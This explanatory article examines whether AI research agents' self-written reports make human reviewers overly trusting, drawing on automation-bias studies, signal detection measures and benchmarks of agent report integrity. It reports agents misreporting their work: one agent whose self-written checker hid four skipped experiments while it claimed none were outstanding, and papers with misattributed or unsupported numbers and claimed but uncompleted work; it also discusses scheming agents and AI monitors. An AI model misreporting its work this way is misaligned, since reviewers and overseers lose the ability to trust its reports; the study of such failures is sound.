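# Do research reports written by AI agents make human reviewers too trusting?

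## What agent-written research narratives are, and how excessive trust is measured

An AI research agent is a system built around a large language model that carries out research tasks with little human direction. Given a question, it writes code, runs experiments on a computer, analyzes the output and writes up the results, often in a document resembling a scientific paper. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of such a document often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, and that people use the numbers in it to decide whether to fund a direction, adopt a method or publish a finding.

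Whether fluent and confident reports make reviewers too trusting depends on both the reports and the reviewers. A report can contain errors that every competent reviewer catches, and a reviewer who approves a report without checking it can still happen to be right. Defining excessive trust therefore takes some care, and measuring it takes more.

### One experiment, from instruction to report

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set nine agents to work on fifteen open problems in computational science and published records of what the agents did. Each problem is a follow-up to an existing paper, in a direction that one of its authors proposed. In one record, Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, works on a quantum algorithm for simulating systems that lose energy. The agent had to replace the algorithm's kernel, a mathematical function at its core, with one whose computing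 needs grow more slowly.

The agent first read an instruction file, `task_spec.md`, which set the conditions for a successful follow-up. One condition was that the experiments had to match a plan declared in advance. The agent wrote that plan, `kernel_plan.md`, and committed to testing four families of kernel at two values of a size parameter, 6 and 7. It then wrote a launcher, the program that starts the experiments, but listed the four families only at size 7, so the four planned experiments at size 6 never ran.

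The experiments that did run left output files and a log. Another program gathered the outputs into `results.csv`, a table with one row per run, and the fitted curves went into `fits.json`. The agent wrote the paper, `report.pdf`, from this material. The program that gathered the outputs also checked for missing ones, but the agent had written it to take its list of expected runs from the launcher instead of the plan, so it printed that 41 of 41 runs were present. After more than 2,600 recorded steps, the agent finished with a message reporting "No outstanding experiments", 41 of 41 outputs in place, and all 16 of its mathematical checks passed.

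A person who reads only that message has no reason to suspect a gap. A more careful reader who opens `results.csv` and counts the rows will find 41 and be reassured. Readers can see the omission only by comparing the plan with the launcher, which they would have little reason to do.

The same run had another kind of shortfall, which the agent disclosed. The instructions required the new kernel to have a measurably lower scaling exponent, which measures how fast resource use grows. One set of fits gave 1.75 ± 0.11 for the new kernel and 1.76 ± 0.45 for the old one, which is no measurable difference. The agent wrote in the paper that the distinction could not be measured in the range it could emulate, and in a later message called this "itself a finding". A reader who accepts the agent's framing along with its facts may not notice that the experiment missed one of its stated goals.

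A *research narrative* is the text an agent writes about its own research: a summary, a paper, a report or a closing message. The *artifacts* are what the narrative describes, namely code, logs, data, result files and the record of actions taken. Lee and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they define a submission as a paper together with its code and execution logs. File names don't reliably show which category a file belongs to. The agent in the kernel run also kept a file called `attempts_log.md`, which is part of the narrative because it is the agent's own prose about its work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues likewise exclude an agent's notes from the evidence when they trace reported numbers to their sources, because a number in the agent's prose does not show that any experiment produced it.

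Alfaqeeh and colleagues assert that busy reviewers read the narrative and skip the artifacts. They did not count how often this happens, but it is plausible given how long the artifacts would take to read. By their figures, the median run by this agent lasted seven hours, and a run's record can contain thousands of steps. In many cases, more time would not help the reviewer much. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what the makers of 24 working research systems had released. They found public code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

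A reviewer who opens the agent's files can also miss that a number came from the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an agent's paper that reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits. A result file lists 0.87487 under a label that names the same quantity, and human annotators judged the number traceable. In another example, an agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a reviewer who searched for it would have found it at once and moved on. But the closest match is a configuration setting, and the annotators concluded that the number had come from the wrong source.

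### Automation bias

Research on excessive trust in machines began well before language models, with studies of cockpits and control rooms. Human factors psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching for information oneself. Following a wrong instruction from the system when other available information contradicts it is an *error of commission*, and missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an *error of omission*. *Complacency* is the related habit of monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

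Both errors can occur when people review agent-run research. A reviewer makes the first by accepting a conclusion that the result files contradict, and the second by overlooking the four missing kernel experiments because the agent's own checker listed nothing as missing.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the classic experiment from the 1990s, in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half had only the map and gauges, while the other half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters warned the second group that the aid could make mistakes but said the other instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and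 gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Aviation Today (2000) reported these rates as 41% and 3%. The aided students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, even though the correct readings were on the same screen.

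Yet the aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. In Skitka's data, aided students got about eleven more right than unaided students on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, but about six fewer right on the twelve that it mishandled. An aid that is usually correct can raise a person's total score while causing errors that the person would hardly ever have made alone. Whether this counts as a success depends on how serious those errors are, which the average score doesn't measure.

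The students underestimated the aid's accuracy but still made errors by following it. They guessed that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and they underrated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar margin. Asking reviewers how much they trust an agent is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they accept.

The obvious precautions didn't help much either. In another experiment, Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs, varied their training, and for half of them added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid. Neither the second crew member nor the added word affected either kind of error. Students who had learned about the two errors by name followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 of six against 3.84 under the usual training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Aviation Today describes simulated flights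 in which nearly every professional pilot also shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of fire, and on a questionnaire afterwards the pilots agreed that the warning message alone was not enough reason to shut down the engine.

How much of this carries over to research review is uncertain. The students could find the correct reading at a glance and knew it was correct. A reviewer may need hours to find equivalent evidence, and the artifacts can mislead, as the completion checker did in the kernel run. Both problems make checking less attractive and should push reviewers toward relying on the narrative. However, a gauge event lasted only ten seconds and competed with the steering task, whereas a reviewer has more time and, in principle, has judging as the main job. The cockpit studies establish that people neglect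 good evidence in plain view when a machine offers them an answer, but they don't estimate how often research reviewers would do so.

### Why higher acceptance is not enough

Reviewers who read a narrative may accept more results than reviewers who see only the artifacts, either because the narrative made them too trusting or because it helped them understand sound work. A decent write-up explains which run tests which claim and what the columns of a table mean. Without it, a reviewer may reject sound work because they don't understand it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn that readers may accept misattributed numbers, which are real values that the agent has attached to the wrong experiment, or reject sound work because they could not check some of its numbers.

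*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong AI output when one would have judged correctly without it. *Underreliance* means rejecting or ignoring a correct output. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones, case by case. Usage in the field is looser. For example, Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, equate automation bias with the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Separating the tendency from the outcome is useful because a person can follow a system by habit without harm as long as the system is right.

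Overreliance is hard to measure directly because its definition includes the clause "when one would have judged correctly without it", and nobody can observe one reviewer judging the same result for the first time both with and without a narrative. Experimenters instead either assign reviewers to the two conditions at random and compare the groups, or record each reviewer's judgment before and after the narrative appears. Both designs require knowing which results are flawed, and Lee and colleagues stress that open research questions have no answer key.

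When the experimenters know which results are sound, two proportions describe the reviewers' decisions. The *correct acceptance rate*, *H*, is the number of sound results accepted divided by the number of sound results. The *false acceptance rate*, *F*, is the number of flawed results accepted divided by the number of flawed results. (The letters stand for "hit" and "false alarm", terms from the study of radar operators and others who had to pick signals out of noise.) A reviewer who becomes more lenient overall raises both rates. The aim is to distinguish this from a change in the reviewer's ability to tell sound results from flawed ones.

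Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with a simple model. Each result makes some impression of being well supported, which one can picture as a point on a line. Sound results tend to fall further to the right than flawed ones, but both kinds scatter around their averages in a bell curve, and the curves overlap. The reviewer sets a cutoff on the line and accepts whatever lies to the right of it. *Discrimination*, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The *acceptance threshold*, *c*, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the point midway between the centers. The two rates are enough to calculate both:

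*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* takes a proportion and returns the point that has that proportion of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the center. Half of the area lies to the left of the center, so *z*(0.5) = 0. Similarly, *z*(0.7) = 0.52 and *z*(0.3) = −0.52.

A *d′* of zero means that the reviewer accepts flawed results as readily as sound ones, and higher values mean that the reviewer is better at telling them apart. A *c* of zero means that the reviewer has no bias toward accepting or rejecting results. Negative values indicate a lenient reviewer and positive values a strict one. The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If a reviewer accepts all or none of the sound results, or all or none of the flawed ones, *z* is infinite, so analysts usually make a small correction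 to the counts.

### A hundred results

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer has to judge 100 results from an agent, of which 70 are sound and 30 are flawed. The reviewer judges them first from the artifacts alone, then from the artifacts and the agent's narrative together, with no memory of the first pass.

| | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Sound results accepted, of 70 | 49 | 63 |
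| Flawed results accepted, of 30 | 9 | 18 |
| Correct judgments, of 100 | 70 | 75 |
| Correct acceptance rate, *H* | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| False acceptance rate, *F* | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Acceptance threshold, *c* | 0 | −0.77 |

Without the narrative, the reviewer correctly accepts 49 results and correctly rejects 21, for a total of 70 correct judgments. With it, the reviewer correctly accepts 63 and correctly rejects 12, for a total of 75. The reviewer makes more correct judgments with the narrative but also accepts twice as many flawed results, 18 instead of nine. The share of flaws among accepted results rises from 16% (9 of 58) to 22% (18 of 81).

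The last two rows show how both can be true. Without the narrative, *d′* is 0.52 − (−0.52), which is 1.05 using unrounded values, and *c* is zero. With it, *z*(0.90) = 1.28 and *z*(0.60) = 0.25, so *d′* is 1.03 and *c* is −(1.28 + 0.25)/2, or −0.77. The reviewer tells sound results from flawed ones about as well as before, but the narrative has made both look more acceptable. The number of correct judgments rose only because most of the results were sound. A reviewer who accepted all 100 without reading them would have scored 70, the same as the reviewer without the narrative.

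The reviewer certainly relied too much on the narrative here, accepting at least nine flawed results that they would have rejected without it. They also accepted at least 14 sound results that they would otherwise have wrongly rejected. The 14 correct acceptances outweigh the nine mistaken ones if accepting a flawed result does less than 14/9, or about 1.6, times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. Above that ratio, the narrative does more harm than good, even though the reviewer is right more often.

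One can go further and ask where the threshold ought to be. Let *w* be the harm of accepting a flawed result divided by the harm of rejecting a sound one, and let *p* be the share of sound results in the pile. In the bell-curve model, the threshold that keeps the total harm lowest is

*c*\* = ln[*w*(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 70% of results sound and both mistakes equally bad (*w* = 1), the best threshold comes out at about −0.8. The reviewer with the narrative, at −0.77, is almost exactly there, and it was the reviewer without it who was too strict. If accepting a flaw is five times as bad, the best threshold is about +0.7, and the narrative has pushed the reviewer a long way in the wrong direction.

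A shift toward acceptance is tolerable, and perhaps welcome, for a team screening small pilot experiments to choose which ones to repeat. Repeating a flawed experiment will probably expose the flaw, while a sound idea rejected at this stage may never be reconsidered. The shift is more dangerous when a reviewer has to decide whether a test shows that a drug or an AI model is safe enough to release, because a false acceptance may go uncorrected until someone gets hurt, while a false rejection causes a delay.

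The share of results that are sound matters as much as how serious each kind of mistake is. If the reviewer's two rates stay the same but only 30 of the 100 results are sound, adding the narrative reduces correct judgments from 70 to 55. The break-even point is 60% sound. Assuming 70% may well be generous for current agents, since 114 of the 135 submissions in the benchmark of Lee and colleagues failed its integrity check, although that check is strict enough that a single lapse can fail a whole paper.

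A fall in *d′* would be harder to justify. If the narrative had doubled the accepted flaws and left the accepted sound results at 49, *d′* would have dropped from 1.05 to 0.27, which could not be an improvement under any weighting of the two kinds of error. One would expect this pattern if reviewers read the narrative instead of inspecting the artifacts, and learned less from it. But an unchanged *d′* does not prove that they kept inspecting the artifacts. They may have stopped opening the files and learned just as much from the narrative, so a study of how reviewers reached their verdicts also has to record what they looked at.

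It also needs many judgments. With 70 sound and 30 flawed results per condition, and treating each judgment as independent, the standard error of each *d′* in the example is about 0.3, and that of the difference between them is about 0.4. A study of this size could easily miss a true loss of half a unit in discrimination, which would be serious. The standard error for the threshold is half as large, so a shift of 0.77 would be clearly detectable. Small studies can therefore detect that reviewers have become more lenient much more easily than that they have become worse judges, and a report of "no significant change in discrimination" from a hundred judgments per condition is weak evidence that discrimination stayed the same.

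## Three views of what narratives do to reviewers

Writers on AI research agents disagree about how reading an agent's own account of its work affects reviewers. Some expect the account to lower scrutiny, so that more flawed results get through. Others expect a good account to make checking easier, which would improve reviewers' discrimination (*d′*) rather than just shift their acceptance threshold. Still others think that human reviewers discriminate poorly with or without a narrative, and that machines should do more of the checking. Few of these writers set out to study narratives. Most write about AI safety research, decision aids or peer review, so applying their arguments to an agent's report takes some extra reasoning.

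### Narratives lower scrutiny

The most developed case for alarm comes from the AI Security Institute, a research body within the UK government. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan to hand over alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended) to AI agents in stages. They conclude that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, the plan could produce safety assessments that are "compelling but catastrophically misleading".

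Their argument starts from the purpose of the research, which must produce an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy that agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

Reaching the estimate requires judgments that nobody can check against an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether an image contains a bus, are harmless because people do them well anyway. Others are *hard to supervise*, meaning that human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Deciding what a test result implies is a central example. Researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and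 watch what happens, so they measure a substitute, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and then judge how much they can infer from it. Tasks that look clear-cut also require such judgments. An agent that probes another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for and how to present what it finds.

Human scientists make errors of judgment too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a system is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

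They also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Some errors will be unfamiliar. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do and a reviewer may not think to look for. Some arguments may rest on concepts that people can't follow, or on patterns drawn from more data than anyone could read, and reviewers can't find the error in an argument they don't understand. Agents will also produce so much research that reviewers will be under pressure to work quickly. Finally, they argue that after training on human approval, the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that reviewers tend to miss.

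The last step concerns how the evidence adds up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of agent behavior. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each paper reports a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming agent passes one time in three, and a reader initially thinks the two are equally likely. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 1 in 59,050. But if the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a scheming agent passes every test, the probability is about 9%, more than 5,000 times as high. A hundred more papers built on the same assumption would leave it there. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. Each of the ten papers could be accurate and honestly written,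 so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

This is a strong argument that errors can survive review, but a weaker one that narratives are to blame, because a reviewer who read all of the code and logs could also overlook an unfamiliar mistake or a shared assumption. Blaming the narrative requires the further premise that reading a fluent account makes people check less. Bowkis and colleagues also argue mainly from principle, and they concede that many current errors are "relatively easy to catch".

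*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) supports that premise. Mitchell and colleagues review studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that its answer was accurate. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. That habit would have misled a reviewer of the quantum kernel run, where the plan listed four experiments that the agent never launched. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills needed to notice problems. If so, reviewers would get worse at reviewing just as agents take on harder work. Much of this evidence comes from chatbots and programming, though, where users often want to finish a task of their own.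 A reviewer whose only task is to judge may behave differently.

### A good account makes checking cheaper

A narrative can also direct a reviewer to the evidence. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They offer this as the reason experiments on AI explanations had given mixed results. They consider it largely irrelevant whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reasoned.

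Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a path from the entrance to the exit, and a person makes the final decision. If the AI answers only "yes", the person must either trust it or solve the maze alone. If it also highlights a path, the person can check whether that path crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, for which finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed solution is quick.

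When an AI's answers are easy to check, a person and the AI can do better together than either does alone, even if the AI is worse at the task than the person. Fok and Weld call this *complementary performance*. Suppose the AI solves 70% of mazes correctly and the person, working alone, solves 85%. A person who can check every answer accepts the 70% that are right and solves the rest alone. If those mazes are no harder than average for a person, the total is 70% + 0.85 × 30%, or 95.5%.

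Fok and Weld tabulated 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer, and the human-AI team outperformed both the human and the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations mostly described which features of the case had influenced the AI. Teams failed to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone in 21 of these tasks. They succeeded in the other three, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the outcomes had been published, so the table illustrates their theory better than it tests it.

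By this standard, a research narrative helps when it directs the reader to the evidence. If an agent reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits and names the row of the result file that contains it, a reviewer can check the number in a minute. A paragraph about why the value makes theoretical sense gives the reviewer much less to check, even if it is true and interesting.

The maze also shows a limit of this kind of help. A highlighted path can prove that a way through exists, but it can't prove that there is none. As Fok and Weld note, an illegal path doesn't rule out a legal one somewhere else. Similarly, no single file can prove the kernel agent's closing statement, "No outstanding experiments", because it claims that nothing is missing. Pointers to evidence should therefore help more with misreported numbers than with omissions. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations*, a page of design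 guidance based on Fok and Weld's paper, recommends such explanations to reduce overreliance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users.

How much a reviewer can verify also depends on the subject. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" domains, people measure success with a clear metric, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but they can run more experiments or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, people can only think and argue, and never get to see the answer.

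Carlsmith is optimistic because normal sciences such as physics and biology have made clear progress, with a lot of agreement among experts, and much alignment research works in a similar way. Someone proposes an interpretation and derives predictions from it, and others test them. People should therefore be able to evaluate an agent's empirical research roughly as well as they evaluate biology. They could then use large amounts of this research to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual work, where Carlsmith thinks the human record is weak.

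Carlsmith accepts that combining many experiments into an accurate assessment of risk is partly conceptual, and Bowkis and colleagues count the same step among the particularly important tasks that are hard to supervise. They disagree mainly about how much useful work comes before that step. Carlsmith thinks a great deal does and that people can evaluate it in the usual way, while Bowkis and colleagues find hard judgments inside ordinary experiments too. Carlsmith also grants that evaluators often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, and that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI. That makes it more important to examine the output itself.

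The historical record comes from scientific communities, which had years to repeat one another's experiments. It doesn't show that one reviewer with a report and an afternoon to read it will reach the right verdict.

Anthropic's automated researchers show that much of an evaluation can be done without relying on the write-up. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had them look for training methods that reduce deception, flattery or one of eight other faults in small language models. Before training a model, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" describing its method, without results. The system froze this text so the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected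 the method if the two differed materially or the paper left out an important detail.

A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which lowers the score for uneven results. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. For each fault, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

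An agent's mini-paper could not raise the score, however persuasive it was. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can decide without the narrative when they have a trustworthy test. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly because such tests exist, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of tasks without them. Someone still has to decide whether a benchmark for deception measures deception. No human reviewers judged results with and without the mini-papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the papers would have helped or misled them.

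### The narrative is not the main problem

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, doubt an assumption behind the concern about narratives, that human reviewers would do well without them. They note that reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. They think any new way of checking agents' research should be compared with peer review as it actually works.

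Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experience persuaded them that people can't keep up with reviewing agents' work in any case. They gave groups of agents a broad topic in optimization or physical science and told them to make progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and eight experimental programs. At three working days per item, which the two researchers consider short for a careful check, one person would need about 160 working days to review it all. Before any person had looked at this material, agents had found and corrected every error in it that the researchers know of.

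One of these errors resembles the failure in the kernel run. The agents had built a program that certifies lower bounds on the solutions of optimization problems, and they reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. An agent later audited the work and found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After a recheck, 188 of the original bounds remained, and a new run of the repaired program certified 203. Some justifications were invalid, but none of the bounds turned out to be false. This result is encouraging about audits by agents, but less so about automatic checkers that agents write for themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira did not have people review the same material independently, and they do not claim that agents did better than people would have.

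They do agree that papers persuade, and they think much of a paper, such as its motivation and its account of related work, exists to convince a human reviewer. They propose instead publishing a short record for each result, with the claim, its assumptions, the checks it has had, and a link to the proof or code. Authors could write a fuller explanation when somebody needs one. Fok and Weld would presumably approve of the record, since nearly everything in it helps with verification.

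The most dramatic evidence for machine review comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to write constructive reviews before authors submit to a journal. These human reviews were unusually good, with 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rating theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the AI review with the human one. GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. The AI reviews won 132 of 134 comparisons, and the other two had no consistent winner, according to *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026). Three former journal editors chose the AI review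 in 26 of 30 judgments.

Using these preferences as evidence is somewhat ironic, because they are themselves judgments of fluent text. According to EconoTimes, the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could hardly tell a correct criticism from a merely plausible one. GPT-5.5 also ranked the reviews without the manuscripts at first, but Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the result held when the model later received them. Erz (2026) adds in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that nearly all the papers were quantitative and that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects.

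An audit of individual claims is more informative. It checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and marked 57 of 1,039 assessments in the AI reviews as incorrect (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 in the human reviews (15.9%). A reviewer who makes fewer false criticisms is more useful, but this error rate doesn't count flaws the reviewer failed to mention, including any serious enough to ruin the paper.

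Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite one from 2026 in which human reviewers for *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another in which two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. On the benchmark behind *CMU Paper Reviewer*, an AI reviewing tool, the earlier model GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. These results suggest that current models can probably write reviews as useful as those of many experts, but they don't show that models catch more flaws in agents' research than experts do. In King and Worthington's experiment, the AI worked from the manuscript, not from code and logs, and an AI that read only the kernel agent's closing message would have had as little reason for suspicion as a person.

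Machine reviewers' errors may also be correlated, just as evidence in research can be. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. They propose combining models from different developers with formal proofs and repeated computations, and having experts check a random sample of what the agents accept. However, a proof checker can confirm that a statement follows from its assumptions but not that it is the statement the paper needed.

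Readers may also distrust narratives from the start, which is another reason to worry less about them. Psychologists use the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it outperforms a human, particularly after they have seen it make a mistake. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a related finding from thirteen experiments, in which people who disclosed using AI earned less trust than people who said nothing. If reviewers react the same way to a report with an agent's name on it, their suspicion could offset the persuasive effect of its prose. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that King and Worthington's editors did not know an AI had written one review in each pair, so they could not have reacted this way.

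Aversion is a poor safeguard, however. A reviewer who distrusts everything from an agent will reject sound results along with flawed ones, because distrust makes the reviewer stricter without making them better at telling the two apart. Distrust also doesn't always affect what people do. The students in Skitka's flight simulations underestimated how accurate their automated aid was and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The thirteen experiments also measured trust in people who used AI, which may differ from trust in a result that an agent reports.

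### Questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- How often do agents' reports misdescribe the work, and could a careful reader tell from the report alone?
- Do people accept more wrong answers when an explanation comes with them, and does this change when the explanation is easy to check?
- Do reviewers who have an agent's narrative inspect its code, logs and data less closely than reviewers who don't?
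- Are experts in a subject any harder to mislead with a persuasive write-up than other readers?
- Does training AI systems on human approval make their wrong results more convincing?
- Do reviewers catch more flaws when they see the evidence without the agent's verdict, or when they have to commit to a judgment of their own first?
- Can independent machine checks find the flaws that people miss, or do they miss the same ones?

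## How far agents' reports differ from the work they describe

Whether reviewers trust agents' reports too much depends partly on how accurate the reports are. If nearly every statement were true, a reviewer who believed them all would rarely be misled. The evidence so far suggests that most agents' reports are much less accurate than that, although the best recent agents do far better than the rest.

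An agent's report can misdescribe its work in several ways. Suppose an agent trains a new image classifier ten times and gets accuracies between 78% and 82%, while an older method gets 84%. If the agent writes that the new classifier reached 90%, it has *invented* a result. If it writes 84%, it has *misattributed* the older method's result to the new one. If it reports only the best run, 82%, that is *selective reporting*. If it correctly reports the average of all ten runs but doesn't mention that half of the test images failed to load, that is an *omission*.

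A reader who has only the report would probably miss all of these. For a reader who also has the files, the invented 90% is the easiest to catch because no run produced it. The 84% is harder because it appears in the files, and the 82% is harder still because it is a real result of the right method.

### How many reports pass an integrity check

Lee and colleagues made the broadest measurement, with a benchmark that includes the quantum kernel run. They told the agents in advance what honest reporting required, for example that every number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then examined each paper together with its code and logs and answered a list of questions. A paper passed the integrity check only if it met every criterion.

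Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed. GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, wrote 11 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, wrote six, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. The other six agents each failed on all 15 of their papers.

Most of the papers that fail this strict rule would still fail if it required only 90% of the criteria. The number of passes would rise only from 21 to 31, and all 31 papers come from the same three agents. The other six agents met between 54% and 67% of the criteria on average, whereas GPT-6 Astra met 98%. How much a reviewer should trust a report therefore depends heavily on which agent wrote it.

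In 90 of the 114 failing submissions, the paper did not match the code. Numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented results as computed when the agent had typed them into the code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's explanations and found many descriptions that were slightly inaccurate. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. A missing tenth repetition would rarely change a conclusion, so the failure count measures how often papers misdescribe the work, not how often their conclusions are wrong.

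The count also depends on the judge. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to review some of the papers, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their points about whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists worked from the papers, so their reviews are of little use for checking the integrity verdicts, which depend on code and logs.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions using the same criteria. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by agents with openly available weights, with Anthropic's in between. The second judge was especially lenient toward Anthropic's agents, but with so few papers this could be chance. No expert settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. Even if the number of passes doubled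 across the whole benchmark, 93 of the 135 submissions would still fail.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. They could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to a recorded result that matched the paper's description. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but only for a different experiment, metric or run. They found no source for the other six.

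The researchers deliberately included many easy-to-trace numbers in their sample. After correcting for this, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. Their corrected figures also imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the results reported in these papers were unsupported, though this estimate comes from small samples.

One paper reports a fidelity (a measure of how close a quantum state is to its target) of 0.9992 for the agent's new method, but in the result files that value belongs to the baseline the method was meant to improve on. In other cases, agents reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of several.

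Searching the files for 0.9992 would not expose this error. Such a search can fail even for numbers that someone has made up, because the files contain so many values. Suppose they hold 2,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them rounds to a particular three-decimal number is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.86

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this on real files by slightly changing the reported numbers so that they were false. About 88% of the false numbers matched something.

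Because chance matches are so common, the count alone can't show their main finding, that the agents mixed up real results instead of inventing numbers. If the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, one would expect about 47 to match something in the files by chance and six to match nothing, which is the split the annotators found.

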